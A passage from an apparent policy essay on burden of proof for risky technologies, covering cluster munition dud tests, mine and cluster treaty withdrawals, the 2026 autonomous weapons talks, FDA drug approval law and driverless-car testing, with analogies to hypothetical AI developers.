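The range was flat and covered with hard gravel, which is ideal for setting off a bomblet on impact, so the self-destruct mechanism was rarely needed. Of the more than 9,000 bomblets tested, only 35 armed properly and then failed to explode on landing, which means the test included only 35 trials of the mechanism. It set off 26 of these bomblets and failed on the other nine, about one in four. Without the mechanism, the overall failure rate would have risen only from 1.11 to 1.38 percent.

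The mechanism could work only if the bomblet had armed, and King and colleagues identified at least 20 faults that could prevent that. It also shared a detonator with the impact fuse, so a bad detonator disabled both. Norway recorded a failure rate of 0.92 percent with a medium firing charge and 1.47 percent with a stronger one, which made the shells spin faster. Israel had guns that could fire with an even stronger charge, but nobody outside its army knew which charges it had used.

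The researchers thought conditions in Lebanon were fairly favourable, with mostly hard ground and gun crews under little stress. They expected worse results from old stock landing in mud or thick vegetation.

More realistic tests were possible. UNIDIR's *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the negotiations from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes an expert meeting at Montreux in April 2007 where someone asked Dullum why Norway didn't run them. He replied that doing so regularly would give Norway a big unexploded ordnance problem of its own.

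There was also a dispute about what counted as a failure. The manufacturer quoted a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 percent, which included only duds that were fully armed. For example, if 350 bomblets out of 5,000 fail but only 35 of those are fully armed, the failure rate is 7 percent and the hazardous dud rate is 0.7 percent. To check whether unarmed duds were safe, Norwegian scientists put them in cement mixers to imitate rough handling. They expected none to explode, but 18 of the 93 M85s did.

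The low published dud rates influenced policy and conduct in the field. In 2004 Norway's government announced that it would accept no more than 1 percent duds in any terrain or climate, believing that its bomblets already met that limit. King and colleagues also cite an earlier Human Rights Watch finding that the promise of few duds had lulled British forces in Iraq into taking less care, so in that respect a reassuring test result made the weapon more dangerous.

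### Who had to prove what

In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo agreed to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", but didn't specify which ones those were. In separate UN talks, Germany proposed to outlaw "unreliable" cluster munitions, meaning those with failure rates above 1 percent, and to let armies keep using reliable and accurate ones for ten years. Others wanted to exempt any bomblet that could self-destruct. Under either approach, a government could have kept the M85 by citing favourable test results.

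The draft for a conference in Vienna that December defined cluster munitions as all weapons that release explosive bomblets and banned them. It left space for three exceptions to the definition, marked "(a)", "(b)" and "(c)", but all three were blank. Any government that wanted to keep a weapon now had to persuade the others to write in an exception for it. Nonproliferation eLearning's *Cluster Munitions* likewise describes the burden of proof as shifting to the states that opposed a full ban.

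The researchers presented the M85 study at the same conference. According to UNIDIR, it "effectively won the burden of proof battle". The draft had already set the new burden three weeks earlier, after lobbying by campaigners, but the study made it very hard to meet by undermining the only evidence that most governments had. Some had little evidence to begin with. At Montreux, a Swiss official had eventually said under questioning that his country trusted its M85s because workers in Switzerland had assembled them.

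The burden of proof may not have mattered much for the M85, since there was by then direct evidence against it. It mattered more for other self-destructing bomblets. At least 17 countries had produced some, but only the M85 had a documented record in combat, so neither opponents nor owners could show whether the others worked in the field. If opponents had carried the burden, those weapons might well have stayed legal.

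It was reasonable to ban the other cluster munitions because the M85, widely thought to be the best of its kind, had passed its tests and then failed badly in use, and the others could be expected to do no better. Without that failure, the case against their owners would have rested only on not knowing how reliable the weapons were. Cedar, the AI developer with no estimate of its system's risk, would be in a similar position to those owners if a closely related system passed the same tests as its own and then failed badly in use.

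### What the convention still allows

Negotiators eventually agreed on a definition in Article 2 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It covers weapons that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It excludes weapons that release flares, smoke or chaff, those that produce electrical or electronic effects, and those designed only for air defence.

The most important exception is for some weapons that do carry explosive submunitions. To qualify, a weapon must have all five of these features:

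- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each one weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each one can detect and engage a single target.
- Each one has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
- Each one has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

Canada's statute contains the same list of criteria. The weapons that meet them are mainly "sensor-fuzed" weapons, which use sensors to find a tank or other vehicle instead of covering a whole area. An M85 shell does not meet the criteria for number, weight or targeting, and its self-destruct fuse burns rather than working electronically.

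The list has no maximum failure rate, which avoids the problem of the Norwegian tests. An inspector can count and weigh the submunitions without knowing how often they fail. The limit on their number also limits how many duds a shell can leave. At a 10 percent failure rate, an M85 shell leaves about five duds. Germany's SMArt 155 shell carries two submunitions, so it can leave at most two.

However, the owners of these weapons did not have to prove their reliability in combat either. King and colleagues noted that testing enough of them to get a statistically significant result would be prohibitively expensive because each one costs so much. Negotiators instead accepted that a few large submunitions, each aimed at one target, would probably do much less harm. That seems sensible, but it meant treating sensor-fuzed weapons more leniently than self-destructing bomblets, based on an argument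 about their design. For other systems that cannot be verified, a limit on the worst harm they can do may also be easier to check than their failure rate.

### The military objection

The strict approach can do harm if the banned weapon would have saved lives. A single M85 shell can cover about three hectares, which is useful against scattered troops or vehicles whose exact position is unknown. Mines slow an invader and let a small army hold a long border. If a country gives up both and loses a war as a result, its civilians may suffer far more under occupation than they would have from duds. An army without cluster munitions may also fire many more ordinary shells, which also do damage and leave duds.

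Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* (2025), which accompanied a new edition of the M85 study, uses an example to answer the point that ordinary weapons leave duds too. An army that fires 500 single-warhead missiles with a 10 percent failure rate leaves 50 duds, while 500 cluster missiles with 950 bomblets each leave 47,500 at the same rate. The comparison is slightly unfair because one cluster missile may replace several ordinary ones, but it would have to replace 950 for the number of duds to be equal. Bomblets are also small enough for a child to pick up.

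The charity also argues that guided missiles, modern explosive shells and sensor-fuzed weapons can now do the same job as well or better. This is harder to assess because the charity gives no figures for what these weapons cost or how many an army could buy. A country expecting a long artillery war might have too few of them. But governments that wanted to keep cluster munitions seldom made a detailed case during the negotiations for needing them, so the military benefit was not much better documented than the failure rate.

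### The withdrawals

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made several of its neighbours reconsider the bans. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it was leaving the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and in March 2025 it became the first country to leave it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

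Lithuania's notice on cluster munitions cited "significant advancements in the technology and precision" of the weapons, including self-destruct features that reduced the danger to civilians. Østern (2025), in *M85 study revisited*, replies that no such improved munitions exist or are on the way. This repeats the earlier dispute about the M85. To support its claim, Lithuania would have to name a weapon with a low failure rate in the field, the evidence that was missing in 2007.

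The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states gave a different reason for leaving the mine treaty. In a joint statement in March 2025, they said that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed more freedom of choice. That reason doesn't depend on mines having become safer. In the language of recklessness, the ministers were arguing that a substantial risk had become justifiable. The treaty applies "under any circumstances", so a government that accepts this argument has to leave.

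A member can normally withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine was at war, so in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several other members objected.

Ukraine never joined the cluster convention and has used cluster munitions against Russian forces, which have also used them extensively. When the United States agreed to supply some in July 2023, Ukraine promised to fire them only on its internationally recognised territory, to keep them out of cities, and to record where they landed so it could clear them later. Ukrainian citizens would therefore face most of the danger from duds, but they would also gain most from driving the invaders out. Hansson's test for a fair exchange of risks is much easier to meet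 here than in southern Lebanon, where the villagers got nothing in return.

The United States has joined neither ban. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that from the end of 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent duds, but in 2017, with too few replacements available, it dropped the deadline and let commanders keep using the older ones. The Pentagon said the cluster shells it sent to Ukraine had a dud rate of no more than 2.35 percent. Østern says they included large numbers of M42 and M46 bomblets, which have no self-destruct mechanism. King and colleagues had found that makers of such bomblets typically claimed dud rates of 2 to 6 percent, while clearance workers reported 10 to 30 percent or more.

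The United States has also loosened its policy on mines. In 2022 the Biden administration limited the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula, but in November 2024 it agreed to give Ukraine battery-powered mines that stop working within weeks. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to reverse the 2022 limits and draw up a new policy.

Well over 100 states remain in each of the two treaties, which suggests that a ban can last even if it ignores context. An exception for countries under serious threat might have made the bans meaningless, because nearly every army that wants to lay mines thinks its country is under serious threat. The rule against leaving during a war exists for the same reason. Its drawback is that a worried government has to leave in peacetime, before it knows whether it will need the weapon.

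The five countries that left the mine treaty are still bound by Amended Protocol II, and the Dutch government's treaty database lists Ukraine and the United States under it too. The five have therefore moved from a ban to a reliability standard with weak provisions on proof. If they lay mines by hand along a border, they can rely instead on the rule about fences, guards and later clearance. Anyone can check whether a fence is there. But armies lay border mines to defend against enemy attack, and the protocol excuses an army from maintaining the fence or clearing the mines if such an attack drives it out of the area.

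## Autonomous weapons: unpredictability as a ground for prohibition

A landmine is the crudest kind of autonomous weapon, since it attacks whoever steps on it without anyone choosing that person. Modern autonomous weapons use sensors and software to find targets, and strike without a person approving each one. Navies have used some for decades to shoot down missiles heading for a ship. Newer ones include drones that circle an area until the software recognises a target such as an enemy radar. As the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points out, whoever launches such a drone knows what sort of object it should attack, but probably not which one it will hit, or when and where.

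Suppose a commander sends six of these drones over an occupied town to destroy mobile radars. In 300 trials in a desert, the software never mistook anything else for a radar. By the rule of three, its error rate in the desert is probably below 1 percent. Nobody has tested it among buses, cranes and rooftop aerials, so its error rate in a town is unknown. The drones destroy one unattended radar and nobody is hurt.

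### What the Red Cross wants to ban

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used so that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people. It said other autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only away from civilians and within limits of time and area. A person should supervise them and be able to switch them off.

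The three verbs set different requirements. To predict the drones' effects, the army must know roughly how often they will hit the wrong object. To understand them, it must know why the software works and where it will stop working. To explain them, investigators must be able to find out afterwards why a drone struck what it did. A drone could meet only the first requirement if thousands of realistic trials showed a low error rate but no engineer could say how the software recognises a radar. Read strictly, the recommendation would ban that drone too. Without some understanding of the software, nobody can tell whether results from one town will hold in the next, so the ban is less excessive than it may seem.

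The commander's launch of the drones breaks the ICRC's proposed rule even though it hurt nobody, because she couldn't predict what they would do in a town. The rule in effect puts the burden of proof on the army. The word "sufficiently" leaves open how much an army has to know, and the ICRC did not suggest a maximum error rate.

States have discussed such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN convention that also produced the landmine protocol. Their expert group worked from a draft, which its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised repeatedly. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances.

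That is narrower than the ICRC's recommendation. It concerns only effects, so an army could use a weapon nobody can explain if it did so over an empty stretch of sea, where the weapon can't harm civilians. It also ties the ban to what existing law requires, and it covers only use. A separate paragraph told states not to make, buy or transfer autonomous weapons they could never use lawfully. In September 2026, In den Bosch deleted a later version of that paragraph. According to the United Nations' transcript of the session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties states already have.

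The July 2026 draft came closer to the ICRC's position. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC praised two of the draft's paragraphs, one banning the use of weapons when their effects cannot be anticipated and limited, and another requiring weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It thought that together they put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. Some delegations objected that terms in the second of these paragraphs had no agreed meaning in the law of war.

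Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that all 128 members accepted a final text on the night of 4 September. The ICRC said afterwards that the ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was left out of the text, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). The text does call on states to limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an operation, and to make sure, where feasible, that someone can switch the weapon off.

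Article 51 is doubtful as a basis for prohibiting the use of the six drones, for the same reason that it is doubtful for a rocket whose accuracy has not been measured. Existing law may therefore be insufficient, although opponents of a new ban say it is enough. An express ban would remove the doubt by forbidding the army to launch the drones when it does not know what they will do.

A ban might also lead to more civilian deaths. If the commander's only alternative is an artillery barrage, the untested drones may well be safer for the town. Russia and the United States argue that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians, and for some weapons they are probably right. But the army doesn't know the drones' error rate, and without it nobody can show that the drones are safer than the artillery.

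### Checking a weapon before using it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each member state, when it studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". A state that skips this review has broken the rule even if it never uses the weapon.

But each government reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. The review has to consider only the weapon's normal, expected use, not every possible misuse. Skipping a review is not a grave breach of the Protocol, so the treaty doesn't require states to prosecute anyone for it.

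Some countries, including the United States and Türkiye, never joined the Protocol. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said in September that it accepted the paragraph on reviews only to the extent of each state's own obligations. The December draft had said that states "should" conduct reviews "in addition to their legal obligations". In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for that phrase to be deleted and pointed out that article 36 already requires many states to conduct reviews.

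A good review of the six drones would approve them for use in the desert, but not in towns until someone had tested them there. If the commander's government did no review, or did one without considering towns, then the government, not the commander, broke article 36.

Such a review is hard to do for a learning system and soon goes out of date. Reviewers approve a particular version of a weapon. If the army retrains the drones' software every week on new pictures from the front, it will have 52 versions in a year. Repeating the 300 desert trials for each would take 15,600 trials, and the army would still not know how the drones behave in towns. Software that keeps learning during a mission changes with no chance to test it. The enemy also adapts, and may start parking radars beside schools or building decoys out of buses.

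A weapon with a low error rate can still kill people by mistake if it has enough chances to err. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen, after the system mistook the aircraft for missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that the batteries had millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft, given about 60 Patriot units and 41,000 coalition flights.

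The December draft contained two measures for learning systems. States were to review any modification that significantly affected how a weapon selects targets, and to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Neither issue was settled in September. France listed both among the subjects that still needed work, and the United States said the group needed more time to decide when and how states should review modifications, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

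The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which it rewrote in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must also stay within the time and area that the commander intended. If they can't, they must break off or ask for instructions. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the military has to test it again.

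Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, such as systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

Desert trials should therefore never have been enough for an American commander to receive the six drones for use over a town. The directive applies to deployment itself, whether or not harm follows, but it is only a department's policy. It sets no maximum error rate, bans no category of weapon outright, and lets the Pentagon judge its own evidence.

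### Who is responsible for what the weapon does

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers could not foresee what it would decide, and may have warned the army about that. The commander sent it out but did not order the bombing. The machine made the decision, but punishing it would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed, and that armies should therefore not use such weapons. Andreas Matthias had named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004.

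Sparrow's conclusion is about whether an army may use the weapon at all, so on his view a launch would be wrong even if it hurt nobody. But his argument depends on the machine making its own decisions in a fairly full sense, and a drone that mistakes a bus for a radar seems more like a torpedo that turns the wrong way.

Michael Schmitt, a scholar of military law, replied to such arguments in 2013 that a human still decides to use the weapon, and that commanders who deploy a system they know cannot operate within the law are responsible for what it does. On this view, the commander's inability to predict what the drones will do counts against her instead of excusing her. It is also a reason to blame her when nothing goes wrong, because she put the people in the town at the same risk.

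If a drone later destroyed a school bus, the parents might say that blaming the commander for taking a risk is not the same as holding someone responsible for killing their children. Alexander and colleagues would answer that she could be blamed only for taking the risk. Moore would probably blame her for the deaths as well, since she could have kept the drones on the ground. So if the commander was reckless, neither view leaves much of a responsibility gap.

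The responsibility gap is more plausible when everyone behaved reasonably and the weapon killed civilians anyway. But that also happens with well-made artillery shells, and few people think it is a reason to ban artillery. A more practical difficulty is that many people usually share the decision to field a weapon. The commander may have received only a manual that described the drones as approved. In that case, most of the fault lies with the officials who approved them for use in towns based on desert trials.

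### Is recklessness enough for a war crime?

Criminal law may leave a gap of its own, which the legal scholar Marta Bo examines in "Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in Light of the Mens Rea of the War Crime of Attacking Civilians in the ICC Statute" (2021). Mens rea is the guilty mind that a crime requires. People who use autonomous weapons will seldom want to hit civilians. More often they will foresee that it might happen and go ahead. Whether they are guilty of attacking civilians therefore depends on whether taking such a risk is enough to meet the mens rea requirement.

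The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the Rome Statute defines the crime as "intentionally directing attacks" against them. Article 30, the statute's general rule, requires a person to mean to cause a result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. In 2009, International Criminal Court judges in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba read that rule as excluding recklessness. Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", so a prosecutor could argue that this crime has its own, lower standard, but the word "intentionally" makes that argument difficult.

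If recklessness is enough, the commander could in theory be guilty, because the crime doesn't require anyone to be hurt. The prosecutor would still have to show that a strike on a lone radar was an attack on civilians. In Martić's case, judges inferred this from the Orkan's known inaccuracy, but an unknown error rate is much weaker support for that inference. If recklessness is not enough, she is not guilty of this crime, even if she didn't care what happened to the town.

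### Opaque software and the duty of precaution

In "Algorithmic Fog of War" (2021), Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers consider the rules that apply before an attack. They argue that armies want autonomous weapons for complicated and changing surroundings, where only opaque software performs well. Although no treaty mentions opaque software, using a fully opaque system could be illegal, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do may be unable to carry out duties that treaties impose.

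Their argument applies well to the six drones. Without an error rate, the commander can't tell whether the drones or the artillery would endanger fewer people, or how much harm to expect from either, so she can't make the judgements article 57 requires. She has arguably broken the law by launching the drones, even though no one was hurt, but the breach would not by itself be a war crime.

If she had no time for trials, article 57 would excuse her from testing. But if the radars were likely to be at an airfield outside the town, it probably would not excuse her from confining the drones to that airfield. Opaque software can also be the better choice. If it confuses buses with radars less often than software that engineers can explain, strictly requiring explanations would lead to more civilian deaths. Kwik and van Engers acknowledge that armies must balance transparency against performance.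 In a case like this, an error rate measured in the right surroundings seems more valuable than an explanation.

### Making the state pay

In "War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons" (2016), law professor Rebecca Crootof observes that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposes that the state that used the weapon should be responsible for such a "war tort", a serious violation of the law of war, even if no individual committed a crime. In "War Torts" (2022), she proposes that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks.

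Compensation from the state would help the families of people on a bus far more than a trial that ends in an acquittal. States also choose which weapons to buy and how much to test them, so those best able to prevent the next accident would pay. The payments would bankrupt few states, so the judgment-proof problem is smaller than it is for an AI developer. Collecting the money is the harder problem, because no international court can hear such claims against a state without its consent. Critics may also worry that rich countries would treat the payments as a fee for careless attacks.

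For the launch that hurt nobody, the commander's state would owe nothing, because war torts, like strict liability, are a harm-triggered rule.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The members of the UN convention met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the expert group's text. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of that text, 66 of them members of the convention. On 29 October, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge members towards negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. But the conference decides by consensus, so a single government can block any proposal.

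At a preparatory meeting in September, which the United Nations transcribed, Russia had said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans and that each state should choose its own form of human control. In a working paper of 4 November, which 日本時事新聞 summarised, the United States said it preferred a non-binding document because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

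Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a binding protocol within a year. They wanted to deal with remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of repeating old discussions first. A milder proposal allowed until 2028.

| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
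| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft by the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Milder treaty proposal | A new protocol | Draft by the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| What states agreed | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

Løvold (2026) describes the last night of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority had backed the 2028 proposal earlier in the week, but its supporters gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, states had dropped both phrases and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus,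 an instrument".

The expert group will now consider how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and whether states need to develop it further. In its 2028 report, the group will recommend whether to adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. It works by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block that recommendation too.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a release that Ziegler (2026) quotes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. It is a step in that it calls for an instrument rather than only the "elements" of one, as the previous mandate did. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and again urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons by treaty.

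States that want a treaty sooner have two other routes. One is article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol, an option Panama raised in September. With 128 members, a majority is 65, one fewer than the number Stop Killer Robots counted. But article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol the same way as the original convention, which states agreed by consensus, so Russia might claim a veto there too. The other route is to negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of the mine and cluster munition bans did.

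South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums. A treaty written without the main military powers would not bind them, and they are the countries most likely to use these weapons on a large scale. Supporters of such a treaty could answer that a protocol under the convention would also bind only the states that joined it, so Russia and the United States could stay out of either.

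## Licences already in force: new drugs and driverless cars

Governments meeting in Geneva could not agree to ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict, but many of them already ban ordinary products at home until the maker has permission to sell them. In the United States, anyone who ships a new drug across state lines without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) commits a crime, even if the drug cures everyone who takes it. If North and South had each sold an unapproved pill, both would be guilty. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove intent, and a first offence can bring up to a year in prison.

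### How drug makers came to carry the burden of proof

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company had tested the medicine's flavour but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law required safety tests, and the FDA could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

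Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to send the FDA its safety tests before selling a new drug. The FDA could refuse if the tests were inadequate, if the results did not show that the drug was safe, or if it had too little information to tell. But if the FDA did nothing for 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could start selling.

Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had to work around that deadline in 1960, when Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She kept telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies. It harmed around 10,000 children worldwide, but it never went on general sale in the United States.

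The scandal helped bring about the 1962 amendments, which ended automatic approval. A drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it. The maker must also supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". In practice, these are trials that compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment.

None of this proves that a drug is harmless. Officials approve drugs that cause serious harms if the benefits are large enough, and they can miss rare side effects. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 patients without a case of liver failure shows only that the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If ten million people then take the drug, as many as 10,000 cases would be consistent with that trial.

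Cedar, the AI developer that ran every available test but still had no estimate of the risk, would struggle to get approval under a law like this. It could prove that it had done its best, but the FDA can refuse a drug for inadequate evidence without finding that the maker did anything wrong.

### Managers who did not know

A company can break drug law without any of its managers knowing. Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, a firm that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. The FDA's *Adulteration and misbranding of digitalis tablets* records that the government prosecuted him and the company over shipments that included digitalis, a heart medicine. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, although there was no evidence that he knew anything was wrong with the drugs.

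The U.S. Supreme Court let the conviction stand by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that anyone with a "responsible share" in an unlawful shipment could be guilty. He reasoned that Congress had put the risk of a bad shipment on people who could at least find out what the law required, rather than on a public that could not protect itself. He refused to define which employees had a responsible share and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries. The statute did protect dealers who held a signed guaranty from their supplier.

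Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that guilt is personal. Dotterweich had not taken part in the shipments or known about them, and Murphy thought only a very clear statute could make him a criminal because of his job. Frankfurter answered that a company acts only through people. If managers were exempt, the firm could treat its fines as a "license fee" for illegitimate business, in the words of a congressional committee.

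John Park's connection to the violation was even more remote. He was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. FDA inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse and wrote to him in 1970. In late 1971 they found similar conditions in Baltimore, and in March 1972 they still found some contaminated food there. Acme pleaded guilty. Park said he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted, but a jury convicted him on five counts, and the court fined him $50 for each.

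In *United States v. Park* (1975), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction and held that the prosecution must prove that the manager's position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. His job title is not enough by itself. The law doesn't demand what is "objectively impossible", so if a manager produces some evidence that he was powerless, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he wasn't. Park's difficulty was that the Philadelphia letter had already warned him that his system of delegation didn't work.

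Justice Potter Stewart thought the jury should have had to find at least negligence. He pointed out that the law under which Park was fined $250 also allowed prison sentences. In 2015 a judge sentenced two executives of an Iowa egg company, Jack and Peter DeCoster, to three months each after their eggs caused a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty, but prosecutors had not shown that they knew the eggs were contaminated. According to a footnote in *Park*, the Senate voted in 1948 to punish only wilful or grossly negligent violations, but the final bill left out that limit.

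The rule's defenders rightly point out that managers decide how much a company spends on checking, so if ignorance excused them, some would avoid finding out. That excuse would protect the managers of Birch, who skipped their tests, but a negligence rule would not. Removing the need for fault mainly affects managers who took reasonable care but could still have done more, and punishing them is the hardest to justify.

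The objection is weaker when the offence is selling without approval. A manager may be unable to guarantee that every warehouse is free of mice, but can nearly always find out whether a drug has approval and hold it back if it doesn't. There are some disputes about what counts as a "new drug". If the law had required a licence, a defence of impossibility would not have helped Cedar's managers, because they could have waited for one even though they could not have found the flaw in their system.

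### What delay costs

Approval takes time, and patients can die while they wait. In "An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation: The 1962 Drug Amendments" (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the losses caused by requiring extra proof. Before the amendments, companies introduced more than 40 new chemical entities a year, compared with about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between drug sales and new drugs to estimate that the number would have stayed at roughly the old level without the law.

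He then weighed the lost drugs against the money saved on useless ones. If many of the earlier drugs had been useless, doctors should have stopped prescribing them as they learned this, but he found little sign of that in the sales figures. He concluded that the law hurt consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases would have.

Critics replied that the fall in new drugs had begun before 1962 and had also occurred outside the United States. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had lighter rules. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Regulation therefore seems to explain part of the decline, though they estimated that it roughly doubled the cost of a new drug.

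Peltzman's evidence about useless drugs is weaker. The FDA reviewed the drugs it had let onto the market between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of them for decades. Sales are therefore a poor guide to whether a drug works, and the amendments probably did more good than Peltzman thought.

Later research supports his general concern about delay. From 1992 drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that this saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, so rushing a decision carries risks too.

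None of this is a strong argument against requiring proof of safety. Peltzman studied the 1962 law, which mainly added a requirement to prove that a drug works, and Kelsey had held back thalidomide under the 1938 law. The research does show that refusing to approve a drug can harm people, and that those people are hard to identify. A patient who dies before a drug arrives usually never learns that it would have helped, and the family has nobody to sue. Officials can expect a public scandal if they approve a dangerous drug, so they have a reason to be more cautious than patients would want.

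### Why test drives are not enough

A drug company can at least run trials before it sells to the public, but a driverless car has to drive in real traffic to show how it copes there. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far it would have to drive to do so.

Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Suppose a company wants to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars kill no more often than that. If they never kill anyone during the test, the rule of three gives the distance:

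3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

Over that distance, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths on average. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers would take roughly 11 billion miles. The company would also have to keep its software the same throughout, or argue that miles driven before a change still count.

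Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving before release could not, on its own, show that driverless cars were safe. They called for other testing methods and for regulations that could adapt as evidence came in.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has since driven almost that far without a human driver, reaching 271 million miles by June 2026, mostly by carrying paying passengers. Its cars have been involved in crashes in which people died, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 where a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo. So the company can't use the simple calculation, which requires no deaths, unless it leaves out crashes that its cars did not cause.

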